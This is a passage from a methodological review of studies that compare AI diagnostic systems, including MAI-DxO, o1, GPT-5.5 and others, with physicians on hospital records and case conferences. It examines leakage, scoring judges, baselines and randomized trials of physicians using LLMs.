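| Balanced accuracy | 66.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

The hybrid has higher accuracy and GPT-5.5 has higher balanced accuracy, so their ranking depends on the measure. Ordinary accuracy favors the hybrid because three quarters of these children had appendicitis, and a system that diagnoses it readily will often be right. Even the rule that diagnoses appendicitis in every child has higher accuracy than GPT-5.5. If both systems' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the hybrid would be more accurate than GPT-5.5 only where more than about 63 percent of children had appendicitis.

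The better choice also depends on how harmful missed cases and false alarms are. In Düsseldorf, the hybrid caught 63 more cases of appendicitis than GPT-5.5 and raised 33 more false alarms. Most surgeons would accept the extra false alarms, because an untreated appendix can burst. In a clinic where only 20% of children had appendicitis, the hybrid would catch five or six more cases per 100 children and raise about 37 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if missing a case were at least about seven times as harmful as a false alarm.

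The hybrid calculates a risk score, so a hospital could also reduce the hybrid's false alarms by raising the threshold for a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 gave only yes-or-no answers in this test. A more informative comparison would set the hybrid's threshold to match GPT-5.5's specificity of 85.9 percent and then count the cases each system missed.

In external validation, the hybrid's accuracy fell only from 85.1 percent in Regensburg to 80.7 percent in Düsseldorf, but its specificity fell from 75.9 to 39.4 percent. Accuracy fell less because appendicitis was much more common among the Düsseldorf children than in the Regensburg test group, where 43 percent had it. The AUROC, which does not depend on how common the disease is, fell from 0.98 to 0.80.

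The hybrid probably did well in Regensburg partly because its inputs include the length of the hospital stay. This is a form of label leakage, because nobody knows the length of stay when a child arrives, and children who have an operation may stay longer. XGBoost could have learned how length of stay related to appendicitis in Regensburg. If so, its predictions would be less accurate at a hospital with different discharge habits.

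The Düsseldorf test was also less independent than it appears. Bateni and Abdolali chose XGBoost over four other conventional methods partly because it did well on the Düsseldorf children. The hybrid's published counts there are identical to those of LightGBM, one of the methods they rejected. XGBoost itself missed 19 cases and had a specificity of 46.5 percent. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is much the same with either set of figures.

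Finally, the tests used generated notes about real children. The datasets contained only tables, so a language model turned each child's values into a first-person account. An audit of 31 Regensburg accounts found errors in 3.4 percent of the facts checked. The accounts lack the abbreviations, copied passages and typing mistakes of real notes, so facts are probably easier to extract from them.

Even so, swapping the two halves of each account changed the results. In Düsseldorf, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 79.7 percent and the hybrid's fell from 80.7 to 76.4 percent, putting GPT-5.5 ahead. In Regensburg, the same change lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 74.8 to 62.4 percent. Because the effects were so large and inconsistent, a single arrangement of the text is a poor basis for ranking the systems.

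### Ten models at a South African hospital

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* comes closer to the full complexity of hospital care. In October 2025, it tested ten models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 539 records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The records included clinical notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports.

Pairs of specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 of the patients. The researchers had picked 139 of these patients largely at random and the other 161 because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most about them. A jury of three language models then compared every answer with the specialists' diagnosis. The table shows the average diagnosis score, from 1 to 5, for the ward doctors and three of the models tested.

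| | Largely random cases | Disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45 | 3.28 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.25 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.11 | 2.73 |
| Ward doctors | 2.88 | 2.58 |

All ten models scored higher than the ward doctors on both the largely random cases and the disputed ones. The largely random cases are better evidence, because the disputed ones were unusually likely to involve a mistake by either the doctors or the models. The models differed much less in score than in price. GPT-5 Mini scored within 5 percent of the best model overall and cost about two US cents per patient.

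The size of the models' lead depends on how the jury's scores are adjusted. The jury scored answers about one point lower than the specialists did, so the researchers adjusted its scores to match the specialists'. On a combined measure of diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and safety, this shrank GPT-5.1's lead over the ward doctors from 0.85 to 0.44 points. The adjustment is less certain for the ward diagnoses, because the specialists had scored only 30 of them, compared with 300 answers from models.

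Working conditions favored the models too. Ward doctors made their diagnoses while caring for many patients, and their notes seldom listed alternative diagnoses, which lowered the doctors' combined score. The models received a record that the researchers had assembled afterwards. The researchers also excluded patients who lacked an essential test, such as those with suspected pneumonia but no chest X-ray. Doctors still have to diagnose such patients, but the study did not measure how accurately the models do so.

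Anthropic's two models answered only about 65 percent of the 300 cases because they accepted at most 100 images at a time. The published averages leave out unanswered cases. This did not distort the ranking much, because scores on the 195 cases that every model answered were similar to those averages. But a model that cannot process a third of a hospital's patients is much less useful to the hospital than its average score suggests.

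The researchers first supplied the radiology reports as tiny, unreadable images by mistake, and had to repeat the test with readable ones. With readable reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28, although it had received the scans both times. Most other models improved by less, and Claude Opus 4.1 did not improve at all. Some of the models' success therefore came from reading a radiologist's interpretation, which a hospital short of radiologists may not have.

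### A thousand admissions and their billing codes

Expert panels are expensive, so some researchers use the diagnosis codes already in the record instead. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), who work at the London company Rhazes AI, planned to compare 18 models this way and eventually tested 21. They used 1,000 admissions, averaging 14 codes each, from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database behind several datasets described earlier.

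The main measure was the hit rate, the share of recorded diagnoses that a model found. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest hit rate, at 97.4 percent. The calculation excluded codes for circumstances such as homelessness and every diagnosis that the judge considered impossible to infer from the record. Many of these exclusions were reasonable, because the records given to the models had no medical history, physical examination or heart tracing. But the exclusions removed 8,482 of the 14,403 codes, and Gemini found only 40 percent of the full list.

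The exclusions also made the comparison between models uneven. The judge checked only missed diagnoses to see whether they could be inferred, so a difficult diagnosis could be excluded for a model that missed it but counted for a model that found it. The hit rates of Gemini and o4-mini differ by 5.6 points, but as a share of all codes, Gemini found almost 8 points more.

The choice of judge affected the hit rate more than most differences between models did. GPT-4o's hit rate was above 99 percent with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 93 percent with GPT-4.1. GPT-4 Turbo accepted some very loose matches. In one case, it counted severe obesity as found because the model had mentioned respiratory failure, which obesity can cause. No clinician checked the judges' decisions in this study.

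Like top-k accuracy, hit rate ignores wrong suggestions, and one of the prompts asked for "as many potential diagnoses as possible". Sarvari and Al-fagih did not count false positives because billing records omit some conditions that patients have, which makes it hard to tell whether an extra diagnosis is wrong. This is a sensible reason, but without that count, a hit rate of 97 percent cannot show whether a doctor would find the list useful or have to search it for the few diagnoses that matter.

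Grouping codes into broader categories does not always solve the problem. *MedGuideX* (2026) reports that a standard table for grouping codes covered only about 30 percent of the diagnoses in ER-Reason, the San Francisco emergency dataset. The researchers therefore used an LLM judge as their main measure to include every case.

### An early warning and what newer models have done

The best-known test on hospital records, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), gave a discouraging result. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues assembled a dataset of 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients, each with one of four abdominal diseases, which many later studies have used. Data rules at the time barred them from sending the records to commercial models, so they tested Llama 2 and four models derived from it.

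To limit label leakage, the researchers excluded patients whose history already named the disease. They kept only the findings from radiology reports, because the conclusions often stated the diagnosis, and blanked out any remaining mentions of it. Some clues may still have remained, a risk that *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* describes for similar records.

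On 80 of the patients, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 points below that of four hospital doctors. On the full dataset, three of the models scored 59 to 68 percent when given all the information, but 46 to 55 percent when they had to request examinations and tests themselves. Changing the order of the test results shifted one model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Some models did better with less information. One gained 18.5 points on cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, when it received only the patient's history and the radiology reports.

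Hager and colleagues concluded that the models they tested were not ready to diagnose patients on their own. That was fair, but newer models do much better. The multi-agent system of You and colleagues, running on GPT-5 mini, scored 94 percent on about 50 of these cases when given all the information. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, used 546 admissions from the same hospital to evaluate systems that choose which tests to order. Of the 383 patients with one of the four diseases in Hager's study, a system running on Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed about 96 percent correctly. The patients and scoring rules were not identical to Hager's, but these differences can hardly explain a rise of more than 40 points.

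Bao and colleagues also added eight other diseases, and the Claude system's accuracy over all 12 was 91.7 percent. It did much worse on some of the new ones, scoring 53 percent on pneumonia and 40 percent on bleeding around the brain, though only 21 patients had pneumonia and 7 had the bleeding. Strong results on four diseases that scans and blood tests identify well therefore don't guarantee similar results on others.

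Diagnostic systems may also have become less sensitive to wording. Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care, which chooses from lists of options instead of writing out its reasoning. When they reordered the options, reworded the questions or changed the format of the record, its accuracy changed by about 2 points at most. They did not run this test on the language-model systems they compared it with, so the result does not show that Claude or the others are equally stable.

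In 2024, a model called Meditron often diagnosed gallstones in patients with cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder that gallstones commonly cause. Decision2Care had a similar problem two years later. Of its 144 wrong diagnoses for patients with cholecystitis, 103 were gallstones without inflammation. These errors matter because inflammation makes treatment more urgent, but they are much closer to the truth than a diagnosis of disease in another organ.

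*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that not every test is available for every patient in Hager's dataset, a limitation shared by the hospital test of DxDirector-7B. The presence of a result can also be a clue to the diagnosis, since doctors order some tests only when they suspect a particular disease. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) describes further precautions with these records, including removing all diagnosis fields and revealing each result only on request. These steps hide the written diagnosis, but the choice of tests can still reveal what the doctors suspected.

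### When the record and the right answer differ

A system can disagree with the recorded diagnosis and still describe the patient correctly. Bao and colleagues give the example of a patient who had their gallbladder removed because of cholecystitis. The only CT scan in the record was from the day after the operation and showed a collection of blood. Decision2Care diagnosed bleeding in the abdomen, which matched the scan, but this was scored as wrong because the recorded diagnosis was cholecystitis. The scan should not have been used to test the first diagnosis, because it didn't exist before the operation.

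The opposite error is harder to notice. If the record contains a doctor's misdiagnosis, a system that repeats it is scored as correct. This is more likely when the notes suggest a diagnosis, because the system can copy the suggestion, which may also have influenced the doctor who wrote the final diagnosis.

Expert panels reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the South African study, the most senior specialists reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the original panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels when measured against the senior specialists' diagnoses. The researchers had chosen these cases for extreme disagreement, so the panels were probably much more reliable on the other 280. The senior specialists could also see both sets of diagnoses, and a well-argued answer from a model may have swayed them.

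When a reliable reference is available, old records are a good way to find a system's weaknesses before it affects any patient. Researchers can run several systems on the same patients, remove a misleading note and measure what changes. Testing at a second hospital is more informative, but only if it has enough suitable patients. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* includes a second test on 20 MIMIC-IV patients but declines to call it external validation, because the group was small and differed from the patients the system was meant for. The paper also notes that agreement with experts on past records cannot show whether the system would change doctors' decisions or patients' health. That requires a study in which the treating clinicians use the system.

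## Comparisons with physicians

A score of 80 percent on difficult cases could be excellent or poor, depending on how physicians would do on the same cases. Many researchers therefore test physicians too. These physicians range from the five rare-disease specialists with a search engine in the DeepRare study to family doctors working from memory. Reviews that pool such comparisons combine very different baselines.

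### What makes physicians a fair baseline

Physicians, like any other baseline, should diagnose the same cases as the system from the same information. The comparison for DxDirector-7B did not meet this standard. The same scorers should also mark both sets of answers without knowing which set came from the system.

The right specialty for the comparison physicians depends on who will use the system. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, so a test that requires the family doctor to name the cancer measures something family doctors rarely do. Family doctors are still the right baseline for a system intended for them, because the alternative is a family doctor without the system. To support a claim that the system outperforms specialists, developers have to compare it with specialists.

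Physicians may also perform worse in a study than in practice. They normally look up unfamiliar diseases, call colleagues and sometimes wait a day to see how a patient changes, but a study may allow none of this. They may try less hard in a study because a wrong answer harms nobody. They may also be tired by the 300th case, whereas a language model is not affected by fatigue.

*Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in the syncope unit* meets several of these conditions. GPT-5 and a specialist in syncope (fainting) assessed the same information about 55 patients, first after the basic examination and again after any further tests. An expert panel decided on the final diagnosis 18 months later, which left time for mistakes to become apparent. The study's weakness is that it included only one specialist, so it can compare GPT-5 with that person but not with syncope specialists in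 general.

### How Microsoft's stepwise test works

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO, or DxO) attracted attention because of its large lead over physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, preprint first posted in June 2025) reported an accuracy of 85.5 percent for DxO and 20 percent for physicians. Microsoft announced the result under the title *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*.

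SDBench tests diagnosis using 304 consecutive case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The AI system or physician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. One opening describes only a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, have not improved with antibiotics.

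A language model called the Gatekeeper, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, supplies the findings. It has the full article, including the diagnosis, but is instructed to reveal a result only in response to a specific request, to refuse vague requests such as "blood work", and never to interpret a result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. By the rule of three, the true rate of such leaks could still be as high as 0.6 percent per response. The physicians in the study made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate about 8 percent of cases would contain a leak, which is too few to explain a lead of more than 60 points.

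Many requests concerned tests that the article did not mention. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this hinted that the request was leading away from the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. This removed the hint and let people and models pursue other lines of reasoning. However, the invented results came from a model that had seen the diagnosis, so they may have included fewer of the false alarms and chance findings that physicians have to recognize as irrelevant in real tests.

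The language model o3 scored each diagnosis on a five-level scale, with a 4 or 5 counted as correct. A diagnosis scored 4 may lack a detail, but treatment would stay largely the same. Since o3 was also the model inside DxO, its scores could have been biased toward DxO's answers. Microsoft's physicians checked 56 diagnoses from DxO and 56 from the physicians in the study, and disagreed with o3's scoring on only five. In four of them, they thought the score was too low. Such bias is therefore unlikely to explain DxO's lead over physicians.

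SDBench also estimates what each diagnosis would cost. A visit costs $300 and can include any number of questions, but it ends when the system or physician orders a test. Software matches each test to a billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. Without this estimate, a system could improve its accuracy by ordering every scan available, and the results would not show the added cost. The estimate leaves out the patient's discomfort, the risks of the tests and the wait for results.

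### The 21 physicians

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians used the same Gatekeeper as DxO through a chat window and could order as many tests as they liked.

The preprint gives DxO's accuracy on all 304 cases but the physicians' accuracy on only the 56 most recent, which the developers had set aside until they finished building the system. This mismatch probably did not favor DxO, because the AI systems in the preprint tended to do slightly better on those 56 cases than on the full set. A paper should still put the AI system's and the physicians' scores on the same cases side by side, so that readers do not have to check whether a mismatch matters.

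Nori and colleagues did not allow the physicians to use search engines, language models or other online sources. This was reasonable, because the original articles are online and a search could have turned up the answer, but it meant the physicians had to diagnose some of the most obscure cases in medicine from memory.

The researchers also encouraged speed by asking the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and did not tell them whether their answers were right. The physicians completed an average of 36 cases each, at about 12 minutes per case. Of their 764 diagnoses, 19.9 percent were correct, and the best physician got 41 percent right. All 764 diagnoses concern the same 56 cases, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

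### DxO and the model inside it

In DxO, one language model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for errors. The table compares three versions of DxO with o3 alone, GPT-4o alone and the physicians.

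| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of DxO's lead over physicians comes from o3. o3 alone scored 59 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the best version of DxO added only 7 more. A single DxO panel without a budget solved about 10 more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

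In the version with several panels, the panels work on each case independently and another panel chooses the final diagnosis. The gain was significant, at about 21 cases, but o3 alone had only one attempt at each case, so the extra attempts may explain part of it.

DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, with larger gains for weaker models. This fits the pattern in the earlier comparisons of multi-agent systems with single models. According to the preprint, OpenAI's reasoning models probably gained less because their scores were already high.

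DxO's lower cost is a more distinctive result. With a spending limit, it matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 focused on an antibiotic as the possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The DxO panel began with a question about hand sanitizer, then ordered a test for toxic alcohols and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

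The cost comparison favored DxO, however, because one of its five roles was to save money, while the prompt for o3 alone did not mention money and instructed the model to ask for "enough questions and tests". Adding a sentence about costs to o3's prompt might therefore achieve some of the same savings. Nori and colleagues could easily have tested this, which would have shown how much of the saving requires a panel.

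### What references add to physicians' scores

*Science* published a new version of the DxO study on October 22, 2026, with a stronger baseline. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports 83.2 percent accuracy for DxO on the 304 published cases and 36.1 percent for generalists who could consult references. The references included textbooks and internet searches, according to the Korean news report *Microsoft Unveils MAI-DxO* (Park, 2026). The new version also includes 325 emergency admissions. The table shows how DxO's lead depends on the baseline.

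| Comparison | DxO | Physicians | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 |
| *Science*, without references | 83.2% | 22.3% | 60.9 |
| *Science*, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| *Science*, emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

When the physicians could use references, their accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher, so DxO was 2.3 times as accurate as they were instead of 3.7 times. Both ratios are correct, but the smaller one compares DxO with physicians working under more normal conditions. Park's report leads with the larger ratio, while the Reuters story *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (The Express Tribune, 2026) uses the smaller one.

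The 14 points may not measure the value of references exactly. Unless the researchers blocked the original articles, some physicians could have found the published case, which would make references look more useful than they are for a new patient. But physicians normally have more than references to draw on, and a colleague in the right specialty might have helped more.

The emergency cases are probably more relevant to ordinary care. Physicians scored about 11 points higher on them than on the published cases with references, while DxO scored 3 points lower. DxO's lead on the published cases, which are famous puzzles, is therefore a poor guide to its lead on more typical hospital patients. Even so, the 95 percent Wilson interval for DxO's score on the emergency cases, 76 to 84 percent, is far above the physicians' average.

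The underlying models have also changed since the preprint. In *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch's coverage, Syzov (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. Syzov attributes much of the improvement to stronger models and a further gain to DxO.

### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. The December 2024 preprint, which supplied some of the results on journal conferences described earlier, had "superhuman" in its title, but the published version does not.

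| Experiment | Cases | Physicians compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal conferences | 101 | Clinicians from the AMIE study | Model more accurate on its first suggestion and first ten |
| Written reasoning | 20 | Fully qualified and trainee physicians | Perfect marks on 78 of 80 answers for the model, 28 of 80 for qualified physicians |
| Decisions about care | 5 | 46 with conventional references | Median score 89% for the model, 34% for physicians |
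| Diagnostic cases from a 1994 study | 6 | 25 with conventional references | Median score 97% for the model, 74% for physicians |
| Estimates of probability | 5 | 553 clinicians | Model clearly better on one heart case |
| Emergency patients | 76 | Two internists | Model ahead, by less at admission |

The abstract states that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments and mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians. Most of those physicians took part only in the experiment on probabilities, which had five cases. They estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test, which is part of diagnosis but not the same as finding the disease. The 553 clinicians in that experiment included 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

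On the six older diagnostic cases, the model scored an estimated 20 points higher than the physicians, with a 95 percent interval from slightly behind to 41 points ahead. Six cases are too few to measure the difference, which could be large or zero. The physicians had references, so the baseline was reasonably strong. The cases had never been public, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them.

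The experiment on written reasoning used a 10-point scale to rate how well an answer documented its reasoning. A physician who reaches the right diagnosis in two lines can score lower than a model that explains every step. Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many of the diseases that a physician must not miss appeared in each list of possible diagnoses. The model included a median of 92 percent of them, but it did not do significantly better than physicians on this measure, which matters more to patients than the quality of the write-up.

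For several experiments, Brodeur and colleagues reused physicians' scores from earlier studies. This gave them a comparison group that had answered the same cases and was far larger than they could easily have recruited. But two physicians scored the model's answers separately, and they agreed only moderately on the older diagnostic cases (κ = 0.42). If these two were more generous than the earlier scorers, the model's lead would look larger.

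### The 76 emergency patients

The emergency experiment avoided that problem. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and used the text of their hospital records. The o1 model and two experienced internists each listed up to five diagnoses at three stages: triage (the first assessment on arrival), after an emergency physician had seen the patient, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other internists scored the lists without knowing their source. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Adam Rodman, a senior author, had thought the experiment "wouldn't work that well".

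The table shows how often each list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close, with 95 percent Wilson intervals.

| Stage | o1 | Internist 1 | Internist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (56–77) | 55.3% (44–66) | 50.0% (39–61) |
| After the emergency physician | 72.4% (61–81) | 61.8% (51–72) | 52.6% (42–63) |
| Admission | 81.6% (71–89) | 78.9% (69–87) | 69.7% (59–79) |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the first internist and 13 more than the second. Its lead over the first internist would be significant by McNemar's exact test only if the two disagreed on 17 patients or fewer. If they disagreed on 30 percent of patients, which is plausible, the approximate interval for that lead would be zero to 24 percentage points. The interval for o1's lead over the second internist would be 5 to 29 points, so that lead is more secure. Brodeur and colleagues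 used a different statistical model and found significant differences at the first two stages.

Averaged over the two internists, o1's lead was about 14 points at triage and 15 after the emergency physician's assessment, but fell to 7 at admission. At admission, o1 was right on just two more patients than the first internist. With disagreement on 30 percent of patients, that result is compatible with o1 being anywhere from 10 points behind to 15 points ahead.

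One explanation is that test results make diagnosis easier for everyone, so physicians no longer need to think of unusual diseases from a few facts. Between triage and admission, the two internists' accuracy rose by 24 and 20 points, and o1's rose by 14. An AI system may therefore help most at the start of a visit, when the record contains little. Brodeur and colleagues emphasize this because decisions are also most urgent at triage.

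At triage, o1 did better than two internists on patients from one teaching hospital, but two internists cannot represent physicians in general. Their scores differed by 5 points, and a third internist could have scored well outside that range. A standard 95 percent interval for the average accuracy of all such internists, calculated from these two scores, runs from 19 to 86 percent. The true average is very unlikely to be near either end, but the interval is wide because two scores give almost no information about how much physicians differ.

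The physicians were internists. Emergency physicians might do better at triage, where they work every day, but internists are a reasonable baseline for the last stage because they care for many of these patients after admission.

The scoring was imperfectly blinded. For about 16 percent of the lists, one scorer guessed whether the source was a person or a model, and more than nine in ten of those guesses seem to have been right. Brodeur and colleagues do not treat this as a problem and describe the blinding as successful because the scorers usually could not tell the source. Any bias would have affected only a small share of the scores, but the model's lead over the first internist at admission was also small.

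### Objections and replies

Neither study let the physicians examine a patient or look at a scan. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that physicians routinely rely on what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is, and that earlier research found models weaker with such information. A text-only test therefore leaves out a skill that physicians have. It can also give the model credit for other people's work. When o1 became more accurate after the emergency physician's assessment, it had been given findings that a person had collected.

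The published cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, as they acknowledge. The emergency cases do not fully solve this problem. Brodeur and colleagues chose their 76 patients at random, but all of them reached the admission stage, so the experiment left out people whom the hospital sent home. DxO's 325 emergency cases were also admissions.

Syzov's report criticizes the *Science* version of the DxO study for giving generalists cases that specialists or whole teams would normally handle. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master all the diseases in these cases. They argue that a language model combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and ask whether researchers should compare it with a physician or with a hospital team. The generalist is the right comparison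 for a clinic with no specialist nearby, and the team is the right one for a large hospital.

Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Brodeur and colleagues mostly used o1-preview, an early version, and expected newer models to do as well or better. That is likely for accuracy, and the *Science* version of the DxO study got its best results from newer models. The published scores therefore probably understate the accuracy of current systems. But a newer model may suggest more diseases or order more tests, so researchers have to measure its false alarms and costs again.

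Besides making the right diagnosis, emergency department staff have to decide who needs treatment first, who can go home and what to do in the next hour. Brodeur and colleagues therefore describe their experiment as a proof of concept. The next step for DxO is a test of how well it triages patients in the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess, according to The Express Tribune.

### Which claims survive a stronger baseline

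Good evidence supports the claim that DxO beats individual generalists on written versions of difficult cases. Access to references closed less than a quarter of the gap. Even the best of the 21 physicians in the preprint, who had no references, was right only about half as often as DxO. A better baseline of individual generalists would probably reduce the lead further but not eliminate it.

The broader claim that DxO is better than physicians does not follow, because no specialists or teams took part. The patients' own medical teams usually helped establish the final diagnosis in each published case, but they had more time and could examine the patient, so crediting them with 100 percent on SDBench would be unfair. A fair comparison would have a group of specialists work through the Gatekeeper. Outside researchers may be able to run one, since Microsoft plans to release the test's scoring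 code and cost-estimation method, according to Park.

A simpler version could use the preprint's data. The 764 diagnoses average almost 14 for each of the 56 cases. Researchers could draw random groups of five physicians, take each group's most common answer and see how much accuracy improves. This would begin to show how much of DxO's lead depends on comparing it with one physician at a time, though it would not replace a discussion among specialists.

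The emergency results for o1 support a narrower claim, that at triage it was probably better than one internist and may have been better than the other. At admission, it was not clearly better than the stronger internist, so a slightly better physician could have matched it. A more convincing study would recruit at least 20 emergency physicians from several hospitals and have each read some of the same records. It would also include patients who went home, since a physician who correctly recognizes that nothing serious is wrong gets no credit in either study.

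## Trials and studies of use in care

Physicians and patients who use a diagnostic system decide what to tell it and whether to believe its answer, so their accuracy can differ greatly from the system's. Suppose a physician working alone diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly and a system diagnoses 80. Both are right in 50 cases, only the physician is right in 10, and only the system is right in 30. A physician who always copied the system would get 80 cases right, and one who always knew which answer to trust would get 90. A physician who accepted 10 of the system's 30 corrections but also replaced 3 correct diagnoses with its errors would get 67.

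Researchers have to test physicians using the system, not just the system alone, to measure how many of its corrections physicians will accept and how many of its errors they will adopt.

### What a randomized control group adds

In the simplest design, physicians diagnose a set of cases, consult the system, and then diagnose the same cases again. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic physicians did this for 40 cases, using suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent among mid-level physicians and from 59 to 83 percent among senior ones. The suggestions probably caused much of this gain, but a second attempt can also raise accuracy.

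The ALLIANCE trial, reported in a 2026 preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to use either Prof. Valmed, an LLM product certified for medical use in the European Union, or their usual resources. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent with the software and from 23.3 to 35.0 percent with the usual resources. Without a control group, the software would have seemed to produce an 11-point gain.

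Random assignment also makes the groups comparable. If physicians could choose whether to use an LLM, those who chose it might be younger, keener or more skilled than the others. Random assignment tends to balance such differences, including unmeasured ones, though less reliably in small groups.

### Physicians with and without an LLM

The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested GPT-4 in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, and its adjusted lead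 over the physicians without it was 16 points (2 to 30).

These scores measure reasoning more than accuracy. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 of the 19 points for each case. Most of the rest were for listing plausible diseases with evidence for and against each, which a language model can do more thoroughly than a physician in a hurry. The odds of an at least partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.9 to 4.0), so the trial is compatible with a useful gain in accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly notes that the interval for the main score excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

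It is unclear why the physicians gained so little from a model that did so well alone. Goh and colleagues had refined their own prompt for GPT-4, while the physicians wrote theirs during the session, and only 8 of the 50 used an LLM at least weekly. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not test these explanations, but later trials changed the physicians' training or the way they worked with the model.

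In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians in Pakistan completed training in AI before researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without an LLM. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM averaged 71.4 percent and those without it averaged 42.6 percent. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). According to a statement by LUMS, the lead researcher's university, the model was GPT-4o and the training lasted 20 hours.

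This is a large gain, but the trial does not show that training caused it, because both groups were trained. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need a third group with the LLM and no training. The physicians without the LLM also scored much lower than those in the trial by Goh and colleagues, which left more room for improvement. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, but the physicians beat it in 31 percent of cases. LUMS attributes this to warning signs and context that the model missed.

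Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues but redesigned the workflow. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its diagnoses with the clinician's, point out disagreements and criticize both. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the model's answer either before or after giving their own. Clinicians scored 85 percent if they saw it first and 82 percent if they saw it second, compared with 75 percent for conventional resources. The gains were 9.9 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6).

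The 75 percent is the average score for the initial answers of clinicians who later saw the model's answers, not the score of a separate control group. The 6.8-point gain is therefore a before-and-after result and may include the benefit of a second look. The 9.9-point gain is better evidence because it comes from comparing the first answers of two randomized groups.

Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement over the earlier trial. But 39 percent of their clinicians used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16 percent in the earlier trial, so experience may also have helped. A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to an ordinary chatbot or the redesigned one could separate the two explanations.

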